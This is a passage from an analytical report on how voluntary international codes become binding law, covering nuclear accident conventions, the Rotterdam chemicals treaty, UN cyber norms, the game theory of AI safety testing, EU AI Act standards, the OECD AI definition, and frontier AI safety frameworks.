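| Claims against helpers | The requesting state takes them on | The same, except for wilful misconduct; a state may opt out |
| Disputes | Arbitration if either side asks | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year; a state may opt out |

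The shared wording is strong evidence of influence. Two groups of drafters would be unlikely to invent the phrase "radiological safety significance" separately. Small qualifications carried over too. Both assistance texts call for the requesting state to decontaminate the helpers' equipment before returning it, but only as far as it is able.

There is also a record that negotiators used the guidelines. The preamble of the assistance convention mentions the IAEA's work on them, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the day after adoption that the reporting guidelines had "served as the basis" for the notification treaty. The influence of the guidelines is harder to separate from that of the IAEA itself. The agency had decades of experience with emergency plans, and its staff could have supplied similar clauses without the guidelines, though probably not in five weeks.

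The Chernobyl accident mainly changed how far the duty to notify extends. For practical purposes, the 1985 experts had tied notification to the emergency planning zone around a plant, so that a state should notify its neighbour if the zone crossed their border. Such zones usually reached tens of kilometres, but the Swedish station that detected the fallout was more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. In a 1989 article reproduced by the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the Austrian lawyer Berthold Moser stressed that the location of the affected country no longer mattered under the new conventions.

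The notification treaty covers reactors of every kind, including military ones, but under Article 3 states only "may" report other nuclear accidents, such as those involving weapons. The 1985 guidelines had also left other events to each state's choice, and five months of intense public pressure after Chernobyl did not change this. Moser regretted the gap and attributed it to nuclear-armed states' refusal to put their weapons under international rules. India complained about it when it signed.

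The Soviet Union had helped to write the reporting guidelines and then failed to warn its neighbours promptly. This broke no promise, because the guidelines were only advice to states that wanted an arrangement. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other governments saw the episode as a reason to make the guidelines binding.

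The same accident also led governments to revise the rules on compensation for nuclear damage, but far more slowly, although they already had conventions from 1960 and 1963 to work from. They adopted a new convention on supplementary compensation only in 1997, and it took effect in 2015. According to a 2006 article in the Nuclear Energy Agency's collection, it had three parties at that point, mainly because states were reluctant to accept a clause that obliged those with nuclear plants to help pay victims in other countries. An accident and a ready text were evidently not enough when parliaments had to commit money, whereas a duty to notify other governments cost almost nothing.

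### Consent to imports of hazardous chemicals

The chemicals codes took much longer to become a treaty. In the 1980s, a country could ban a pesticide while its factories kept exporting it to countries with few inspectors or laboratories. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted the London Guidelines, which covered information on chemicals in trade, in 1987. At first, both relied on exchanging information. According to IISD's *Rotterdam Convention*, policymakers amended both in 1989 to add a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent.

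The procedure starts when a government bans or severely restricts a chemical for health or environmental reasons and reports this to the secretariat. Experts review the decision and prepare a decision guidance document, which sets out the risks and the reasons for the ban or restriction. The secretariat sends the document to every participating country, and each one replies. *National Implementation of the International Prior Informed Consent Procedures* describes the options under the later treaty: a government can accept imports, refuse them, accept them on conditions, or send an interim response while it decides. The secretariat circulates the replies so that exporting countries know which countries refuse or limit imports of the chemical.

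Suppose a European country bans an insecticide because it poisons farm workers. Kenya can read the reasons for the ban, refuse imports of the insecticide, and expect exporting governments to tell their companies. Tanzania can accept it for use by trained sprayers only. When the procedure was voluntary, neither country would have had a legal remedy if an exporter ignored its decision.

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments called for a binding version. Negotiations began in 1996, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. Peter Hough describes it as giving legal force to Article 9 of the FAO code. He also says that the code was inspired by the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Governments adopted the treaty nearly fourteen years after that disaster.

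During those years, officials ran the procedure and learned where it was weak. The differences between the old rules and the treaty are indirect evidence of what they learned:

- A single country's ban had been enough to bring a chemical into the voluntary procedure. The treaty normally requires bans in two different regions of the world, which makes it less likely that one country's climate or farming methods will decide the matter.
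- Many importing governments were slow to reply. The treaty generally bars exports to a silent party for a year, unless the chemical is already registered or in use there or its government agrees.
- An importing country could in theory use a refusal to protect its own producers. Under the treaty, a party that refuses a chemical must also stop making it for domestic use and refuse it from every other source.

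Confirming that experience prompted each change would require the drafting record. The two procedures are clearly linked, though, because governments kept the voluntary one running while they waited for ratifications. FAO writes that the original version lasted until September 1998, when governments replaced its rules with the treaty's, still on a voluntary basis. The Rotterdam Convention's secretariat says the voluntary procedure ceased on 24 February 2006, two years after the treaty took effect. By the time the treaty took effect, ministries had practised its duties for more than five years without being bound by them. This trial period probably made ratifying less daunting, and none of the other treaties discussed so far had one. The convention now has more than 160 parties.

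### Why chrysotile asbestos is still not on the list

Chemicals became harder to add to the list once the procedure was legally binding. While it was voluntary, FAO and UNEP added them with advice from a joint group of experts. Under the treaty, a Chemical Review Committee recommends a chemical, and the parties must then agree by consensus to list it, so a single government can block a listing.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the best-known substance to be kept off the list. Builders have used it in roofing and cement pipes, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes all forms of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans. The review committee found that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, but the parties have repeatedly failed to agree since 2006. Canada, then an exporter, blocked the listing in 2011, and Russia and Kazakhstan have been among the objectors since. They argue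 that people can use chrysotile safely with proper controls. A listing would not ban it, because importing countries could still accept it, but producers expect that many would refuse.

Blue asbestos, or crocidolite, was on the voluntary list, and negotiators carried it over into the treaty in 1998 with little trouble. The contrast with chrysotile doesn't prove that legal force was the obstacle to listing chrysotile, because hardly anyone traded crocidolite by then, whereas chrysotile makes up nearly all the asbestos still sold. Exporters might have fought a voluntary listing of chrysotile too. But the treaty clearly added a veto, and it gave exporting governments a better reason to use it, since other parties must now enforce an importer's refusal.

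Some parties have proposed a second list, to which a large majority could add chemicals when consensus fails, but the proposal had not won enough support by 2025. Even with the consensus rule, parties have roughly doubled the original list of 27 chemicals. The veto matters most for the few heavily traded substances, where importers arguably need the information most.

### The UN's norms for cyberspace

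In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. For example, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online, or attack another country's critical infrastructure or computer emergency response teams. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column by a defence and technology adviser, recounts how the next group broke down in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war, and how the General Assembly then set up two rival bodies. One was sponsored by Russia and open to all members, and the other was smaller and backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. A permanent UN mechanism, also non-binding, has since taken over the work.

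Russia has wanted a cyber treaty for years, and in 2023 it circulated an outline with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. Supporters of a treaty argue that states can ignore voluntary norms without legal consequences, and that existing law leaves too much unsettled, such as when a cyber operation counts as an armed attack. Cuba objected in 2017 that applying the right of self-defence to cyberspace would give powerful states a pretext for military retaliation. Microsoft also called for a treaty that year, a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians, partly because state attacks often pass through or hit private networks.

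The United States, EU members and several allies reply that the UN Charter and the laws of war already apply online, and that negotiating a new treaty might suggest that they don't. They doubt anyone could verify compliance, because states can easily hide attack software and route it through other countries. They also distrust Russia's preferred term, "information security", which could cover political speech as well as attacks on computers, and which could therefore help governments justify censorship. Many add that states should carry out the existing norms before writing new ones.

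Drafters could address the objection about censorship by limiting a treaty to attacks on computer systems, if Russia accepted that. The objection that existing law is enough is hard to reconcile with the breakdown of 2017, when the experts could not agree on how that law applied. The most serious objection is the problem of verification. States have made arms treaties without it, including the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke that ban on a large scale, so the precedent does little to reassure sceptics.

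Rival governments can agree on binding rules for some cyber matters. In 2019 the United States and EU members voted against Russia's proposal to negotiate a UN cybercrime treaty, but they joined the talks, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. The treaty deals with criminals and police cooperation. States that follow the 2015 norms have to restrain their own intelligence services and armed forces, which is a much larger concession.

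### What separates the cases

The best explanation for the different outcomes seems to be whose conduct the rules restrict. The nuclear conventions deal with accidents, which no government wants, and the Rotterdam Convention deals mostly with companies' exports. The cyber norms cover things states do deliberately and consider useful. The nuclear case also supports this explanation because the drafters made reporting accidents with nuclear weapons optional, even at the height of the alarm over Chernobyl.

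A second difference is that powerful states wanted a treaty on nuclear accidents at the same time. The Soviet Union and the United States both took part, during the Cold War. On cyberspace, Russia wants a treaty and the United States does not. Shaffer and Pollack would expect soft law in that situation to remain non-binding or split into rival texts. The Indian Express column similarly concludes that consensus norms need the main adversaries to take part. However, they took part in 2015 and 2021 without agreeing on a treaty, so their participation may be necessary but is not enough.

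The form of the text probably mattered too. A list of facts to report, a contact point or a reply form can become a legal duty with little more than a change from "should" to "shall". A binding rule against attacking critical infrastructure would need a definition of the infrastructure, a way to prove who attacked it and some agreed consequence. The cyber talks have moved fastest on procedure. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, much like the one in the nuclear guidelines, though joining is voluntary.

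Disasters only partly explain why voluntary codes become treaties. Chernobyl determined the timing of the nuclear conventions, as the tanker accidents did for MARPOL, but the 1996–98 talks on chemicals began without a comparable disaster. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage, but it did not lead to a treaty on state conduct in cyberspace.

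Three cases can't show which of these differences matters most, because the cyber norms differ from the other two codes in several ways at once. A fourth case helps somewhat. In 1972 the IAEA issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, which sorted the material by how dangerous it was. States adopted a convention with the same kind of categories in 1979, without a disaster to prompt them, and it entered into force in 1987. Watanabe's summary shows that the convention's rules on physical protection applied to international transport, while the recommendations had also covered domestic use and storage. As before, governments accepted rules against criminals but kept more freedom over what happened on their own sites.

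That makes the explanation more plausible, though the bias toward remembering successes affects voluntary codes as much as treaties. The cyber norms may also just be slow to become a treaty. They are eleven years old, and prior informed consent was still voluntary in 1996, eleven years after FAO adopted its pesticide code. By then, however, governments had agreed to negotiate a treaty and had started the talks.

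## How do AI safety standards differ from technical standards?

Companies face a choice over AI safety similar to the one governments face over the cyber norms. A technical standard usually helps the firm that follows it, whereas a safety standard can slow that firm down and raise its costs while its rivals carry on as before.

A British electrical plug is subject to both kinds of rule. Its pins must fit the socket, and this rule needs hardly any enforcement because a manufacturer that changed their size would sell almost nothing. The plug must also contain a fuse, which cuts the current if there is a fault. This rule needs inspectors and penalties because a plug without a fuse is slightly cheaper to make and fits the socket just as well. British safety officials keep having to order recalls of such plugs.

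### Why technical standards can spread by themselves

A file format has little value to a single user, but each new user gives all the others one more person to exchange files with. As in the focal-point game, nobody gains by switching alone.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, in which systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, in which countries' rules deliberately overlap. Safety standards mainly offer regulatory interoperability. A developer that sells in five countries would rather run one test that all five accept than five different tests. But this benefit depends on governments requiring tests, because a developer with no such duty saves more by running none.

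### Safety testing as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to spend three months testing a new model for dangerous capabilities. The payoffs below are invented.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | Both get 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A skips | A gets 4, B gets 0 | Both get 1 |

If firm B tests, firm A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets A reach the market first. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case, and so does B. Both therefore skip and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test doesn't solve it, because each firm would still gain by breaking the promise.

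*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports the concern that without international collaboration, competition could lead states to neglect safety. Pasqua makes a similar point about companies, which may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial pressure is strong.

However, developers release models repeatedly, which can change the result. Suppose each firm tests until it sees the other skip, and then never tests again. Whether this threat keeps both firms testing depends on the discount factor, d, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now.

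A firm that skips testing gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The present value of those losses is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d/(1 − d). Testing is at least as good as skipping if 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1/3.

Even a profitable company may fail to meet this condition, because the discount factor includes the chance that there will be a next round. A developer might value next year's profits at 90% of this year's, but see only a 30% chance that the competition will still be open by then. Its discount factor would then be 0.27, so it would skip. A firm could reason like this if it expected the first very powerful system to settle the race.

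The calculation also assumes that each firm sees every breach. If a rival discovers a breach with probability q, the expected loss falls to 2qd/(1 − d), and the required discount factor rises to 1/(1 + 2q).

| Chance of discovery | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 0% | 1, so testing fails for any firm that discounts the future at all |

Breaches of a testing standard are easy to hide. Outsiders can see the released model but not how carefully the developer tested it, and a developer can run a weak test and call it thorough. A rival will notice lost sales, but sales fall for many reasons, so the loss doesn't show that another developer breached the standard. Audits and public reports are useful even if they don't make the tests better, because they make breaches more likely to be detected.

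Low uptake is weaker evidence against a safety standard than against a technical one. Firms that don't adopt a file format probably don't want it, but firms that don't adopt a safety test may only be waiting for others to go first, and they might all accept a rule that bound everyone. A little-used safety standard could therefore be a better candidate for a treaty than its uptake suggests. A treaty can also address the fear of going first by binding nobody until enough states have joined, as MARPOL did.

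### When safety pays and compatibility doesn't

Customers can change the payoffs. Suppose buyers pay a premium worth 1.5 to any developer that tests. If both developers test, each gets 4.5, more than the 4 it would get by skipping alone. If its rival skips, a developer gets 1.5 by testing and 1 by skipping. Testing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, without a treaty or a threat. Any premium above 1 has this effect, provided that buyers can tell who really tested.

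As large customers, governments can insist on proof. Wasi, Islam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that AI governance needs shared technical formats as well as laws, and cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. The software bill of materials became a de facto requirement through an American executive order and later purchasing rules, without a treaty. Similarly, American fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because they paid for the damage from fires that faulty equipment caused.

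These rewards are likely to be weakest for the most severe risks. A hospital will pay for a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes, since its own patients benefit. It has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the same model can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. Insurers have limited funds, so they would probably cap or exclude cover for a catastrophe on that scale.

Technical standards don't always spread smoothly, either. Apple kept its own iPhone charging connector for years and earned money by licensing it to accessory makers, while most other manufacturers moved to USB-C. The EU eventually required USB-C on new phones from the end of 2024, over Apple's objections. Wasi and colleagues warn that large firms can turn standards into trade barriers, for example by tying them to proprietary tools or making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. The difference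 in incentives is therefore a tendency with many exceptions in both directions.

### How a voluntary food standard counted against the EU

A treaty can give a voluntary standard legal force without naming it. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim.

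In 1989 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European waters. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard for canned sardines let sellers call other species "sardines" if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained to the WTO, and the case, EC-Sardines, reached its Appellate Body in 2002.

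The Europeans argued that the standard should not count because Codex had not adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body held that the agreement does not require consensus for standards from a recognised international body. The Europeans also said that their consumers expected "sardines" to mean the European species. The Appellate Body required Peru to show that the Codex standard could still protect consumers and fair competition. It found that Peru had done so, since shoppers can tell from a qualified name that the fish is different. In 2003 the EU changed its rule to let sellers use "sardines" together with the scientific name of another species.

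The ruling matters for standards with limited support, because a government could lose a case over a text it had never agreed to follow. It is unclear how far the ruling extends to AI. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more clearly to a medical device containing AI than to a chatbot sold as an online service. A state whose companies follow an ISO standard might argue that the EU should have based its product rules on that standard. The EU could reply that the standard does too little to protect people's rights. The WTO has not yet ruled on either argument for an AI standard. If AI standards gained this legal force, the committees that write them could become as contentious as Codex did.

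### The presumption of conformity in the EU AI Act

The EU attaches legal effects to standards deliberately. The AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or medical devices. For example, these systems must be appropriately accurate and secure. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail.

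The Commission sends its request to CEN and CENELEC, the bodies for general and electrotechnical standards, and their joint committee on AI drafts the text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

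Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it follows a cited harmonised standard, an authority that suspects a breach has to show what is wrong. If it uses a different method, the company must prove that the method satisfies the EU AI Act. Following the standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably do so because it is easier. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it.

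### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final formal vote if national members support it at the enquiry stage, and the committee deals with their comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus.

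The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and checks its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, but the presumption applied only after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates that citation to 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption covers Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The company with the ranking software can use EN 18286 to show that it has such a system, but not that its rankings are accurate.

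The other standards were still in development in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members in May, as did its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, whose catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of conformity.

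Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the law's high-risk duties. When the Commission proposed the postponement, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, says that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It moved the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

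The standards were missing, and the official explanation for the postponement is at least partly true, but it is harder to say how much of the delay their absence caused. TRT World also mentions lobbying by large technology companies and concerns from Washington, and a government under such pressure might welcome a technical reason to postpone.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, with final dates in case these were delayed. That would have given the standards committee considerable influence over when the law took effect. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

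In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to standard-setting in general. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, these would cut the average development time from six years to four and clarify when the Commission may use its own "common specifications" as a fallback. Four years is still a long time in AI, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT four years before the proposal.

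Complaints about the EU's AI standards concern transparency as well as speed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve transparency around these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An inquiry document shows that the complainant had also asked about the range of experts on the drafting committee. The committee's membership matters because a technical text can contain political choices.

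### What a dangerous-capability test leaves open

An AI safety standard might require a test of whether a model helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, and that one of his hypothetical examples is a randomised trial with non-experts. In practice, the participants would need a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills.

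A standards body could specify how to recruit participants, how long they work, whether to switch off the model's safeguards, and how to report the results. These details matter because changing the wording of a prompt can substantially alter a model's score. A common reporting format would also let governments compare models from different developers.

Suppose 20 of 200 people (10%) complete the task using only the internet, and 32 of another 200 (16%) complete it with the model's help. A standard can define how to calculate the uncertainty in that 6-point increase. Here, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 13 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the success rate.

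The standard can't determine whether the developer may release the model. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and this result probably doesn't prove it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed an AI treaty, want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, and the result doesn't provide that either. The same data would therefore allow the release under the first rule and block it under the second. Even a much larger trial that measured the increase precisely wouldn't determine how large an increase society should accept.

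Someone must also decide which developers have to pause. If only the developer that found the problem pauses, it gets the payoff of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma while its rival continues. Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga have proposed that other developers pause related work too. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving an international network of government AI safety institutes the authority to halt development when risks are unacceptable. A standards body has no power to impose either arrangement.

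Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make AI safety evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not serve as a certification that a system is safe. A treaty that included today's test methods in its main text could soon be out of date, so it would be better to put them in an annex that experts can amend. The ILO and the IMO already use faster amendment procedures for technical rules.

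Questions of method and politics sometimes overlap. Many treaty proposals apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Counting the operations is partly political because experts disagree about whether to include computing done after the main training run, and the answer affects which models the treaty covers. The choice of threshold is openly political. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start their controls at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

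The same difficulty arises with the European standards. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but does not define that level. A standard on risk management can specify how the provider makes and records this judgement. If it also set the level, a technical committee would be deciding how much harm the public should tolerate.

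### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for an organisation rather than for a particular model. Independent bodies, not ISO, certify companies. The auditors a company hires check that the company has an AI policy, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems. The company must also review a list of recommended controls and explain which ones it uses.

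The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might refuse to release a model that gives any measurable help with biological weapons, while another might release one that gives a little. Both could hold valid certificates if they followed their own procedures. The auditors don't test models for dangerous capabilities, and the standard sets no level at which a developer must stop.

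Wasi and colleagues use ISO 27001, an older information security standard, to explain the limitation. It governs how a company manages security, but AI rules must also cover how a deployed model behaves. A model can respond unexpectedly to prompts nobody considered at certification. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure, so the criticism applies to it too.

The certificate still has some value. A company with clear records and named decision-makers is easier to audit, and its staff learn to carry out risk assessments that a later law might require. Customers can ask for a certificate when they compare suppliers, which gives companies a commercial reason to obtain one. Treaty drafters could borrow the standard's requirements for documentation and internal audits, but they would need another source for limits on dangerous capabilities.

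## Which voluntary AI standards have already passed into binding law?

Binding AI law already includes two major provisions that came from voluntary texts. The first is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU and the Council of Europe copied almost word for word. The second is AI companies' voluntary commitment to write a framework that names dangerous capabilities and sets out a response to each. Three American states now legally require this of the largest developers, and the EU has included a similar framework in its code of practice.

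### How the OECD's definition became law

The OECD defined "AI system" in its May 2019 Recommendation, which contains its AI Principles. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues report in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) that 38 OECD members and eight other governments support this non-binding text. The US Congress copied the definition into a law on federal AI research that took effect in January 2021. That law mostly set out how agencies should organise research, so the definition imposed no costs on AI companies.

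The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered software built with certain listed techniques, such as machine learning or statistical methods, though it kept the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives. In June 2023 the European Parliament replaced the list with a definition much closer to the OECD's. GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, reported that the aim was to match the OECD, and that Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28.

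The OECD then revised its definition on 8 November 2023, in the last weeks of the negotiations on the Act. IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported two days later that the new version would inform the EU's definition. The table compares the official OECD text of 2019 with the three later texts.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3 | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 |
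|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
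| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" instead of "can influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and "may exhibit adaptiveness" | As OECD 2023 |

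Whether a program meets the Act's definition of an AI system depends mostly on the verb "infers". Suppose a benefits office uses a program that refuses any applicant whose income is above a figure that an official typed in. That program is not an AI system, because it only applies a human rule. If the office instead trains a model on past decisions to work out which applicants to refuse, it is using an AI system. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission calls the definition decisive for the scope of the Act. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's list of prohibited practices.

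### Who copied whom?

The shared wording easily meets the first test of influence, since two groups of drafters are unlikely to have independently written "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The autonomy clause is even stronger evidence. The OECD dropped "operate with varying levels" in 2023 because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept the phrase, so its law combines the OECD's new text with part of the old one.

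The drafters also left a clear record that they meant to align the texts. The European Commission's *Recital 12* reproduces the Act's official explanation that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the convention, Article 2 is drawn from the OECD definition of 8 November 2023, which the drafters chose partly to harmonise terminology across countries.

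But the OECD also borrowed from the EU, and some of the wording that the EU appears to have taken from the OECD first appeared in EU drafts. Parliament's text of June 2023 had "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted either phrase. The Commission's 2021 proposal had listed "content" among the outputs. The OECD explained that it replaced "real" with "physical" to match other international processes.

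The Council of Europe's convention seems to draw on the EU's AI Act too. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the convention's explanatory report uses the same words, which are not in the OECD's definition. The report also lists the Act among the texts that negotiators took into account.

On the third test, the best rival explanation for the shared wording is that the same governments and experts worked on all these texts. EU member states belong to the OECD, and the Commission negotiated the convention for the EU, so it is hard to say how much the OECD influenced each phrase. Still, the Commission first proposed a different kind of definition and then dropped it, which is good evidence that the OECD's text changed the law. The OECD now lists the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the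 United Nations among the users of its definition.

However, most rich countries had endorsed the OECD's principles before the EU used them. A definition is also easy to copy, because it places no duty on anyone until a legislature attaches one to it.

### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

The safety frameworks are a better test, because almost nobody had one at first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after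 safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained critical.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a common version of these promises. They included Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. More organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025.

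The strongest clause in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the ETO AGORA database of AI policy texts, is the companies' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The Seoul commitments added a public deadline and included firms that had made no such promise before. They set no thresholds. According to the UK government, companies would choose their own after taking advice from governments "as appropriate". Governments took on the harder task of setting shared thresholds but did not finish it in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to develop them, for example on help with biological and chemical weapons. None of the laws that followed contains such a threshold.

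The deadline seems to have worked, at least in getting companies to publish frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit in February 2025, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. By then, a practice that two companies had started in 2023 was common among the largest developers.

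### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act gives little detail on how to assess or reduce these risks, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework that sets out tiers of risk, the tests it will run and the safeguards it plans for each tier.

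The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments about what a framework must cover. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also give the whole framework to the EU's AI Office. The code is weaker on publication, because the Seoul signatories promised a public document, while the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

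Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Every company the Act covers must still comply with the Act, and the Commission can fine those that don't up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is a convenient way to show compliance, which gives it some of the practical force of a harmonised standard.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views on whether the code will change what companies do outside Europe. One is that European rules won't spread as the EU's privacy rules did, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the full set of documents only for European customers. The other is that they will spread, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a different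 model for each market costs too much. Each view seems right about part of the code. A company can easily write a risk report only for Brussels, but when it protects a model's weights against theft, it protects the same file for every market.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned the voluntary practice of publishing a framework into a legal duty. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the framework duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, which safeguards they apply, and how they review both before releasing a model.

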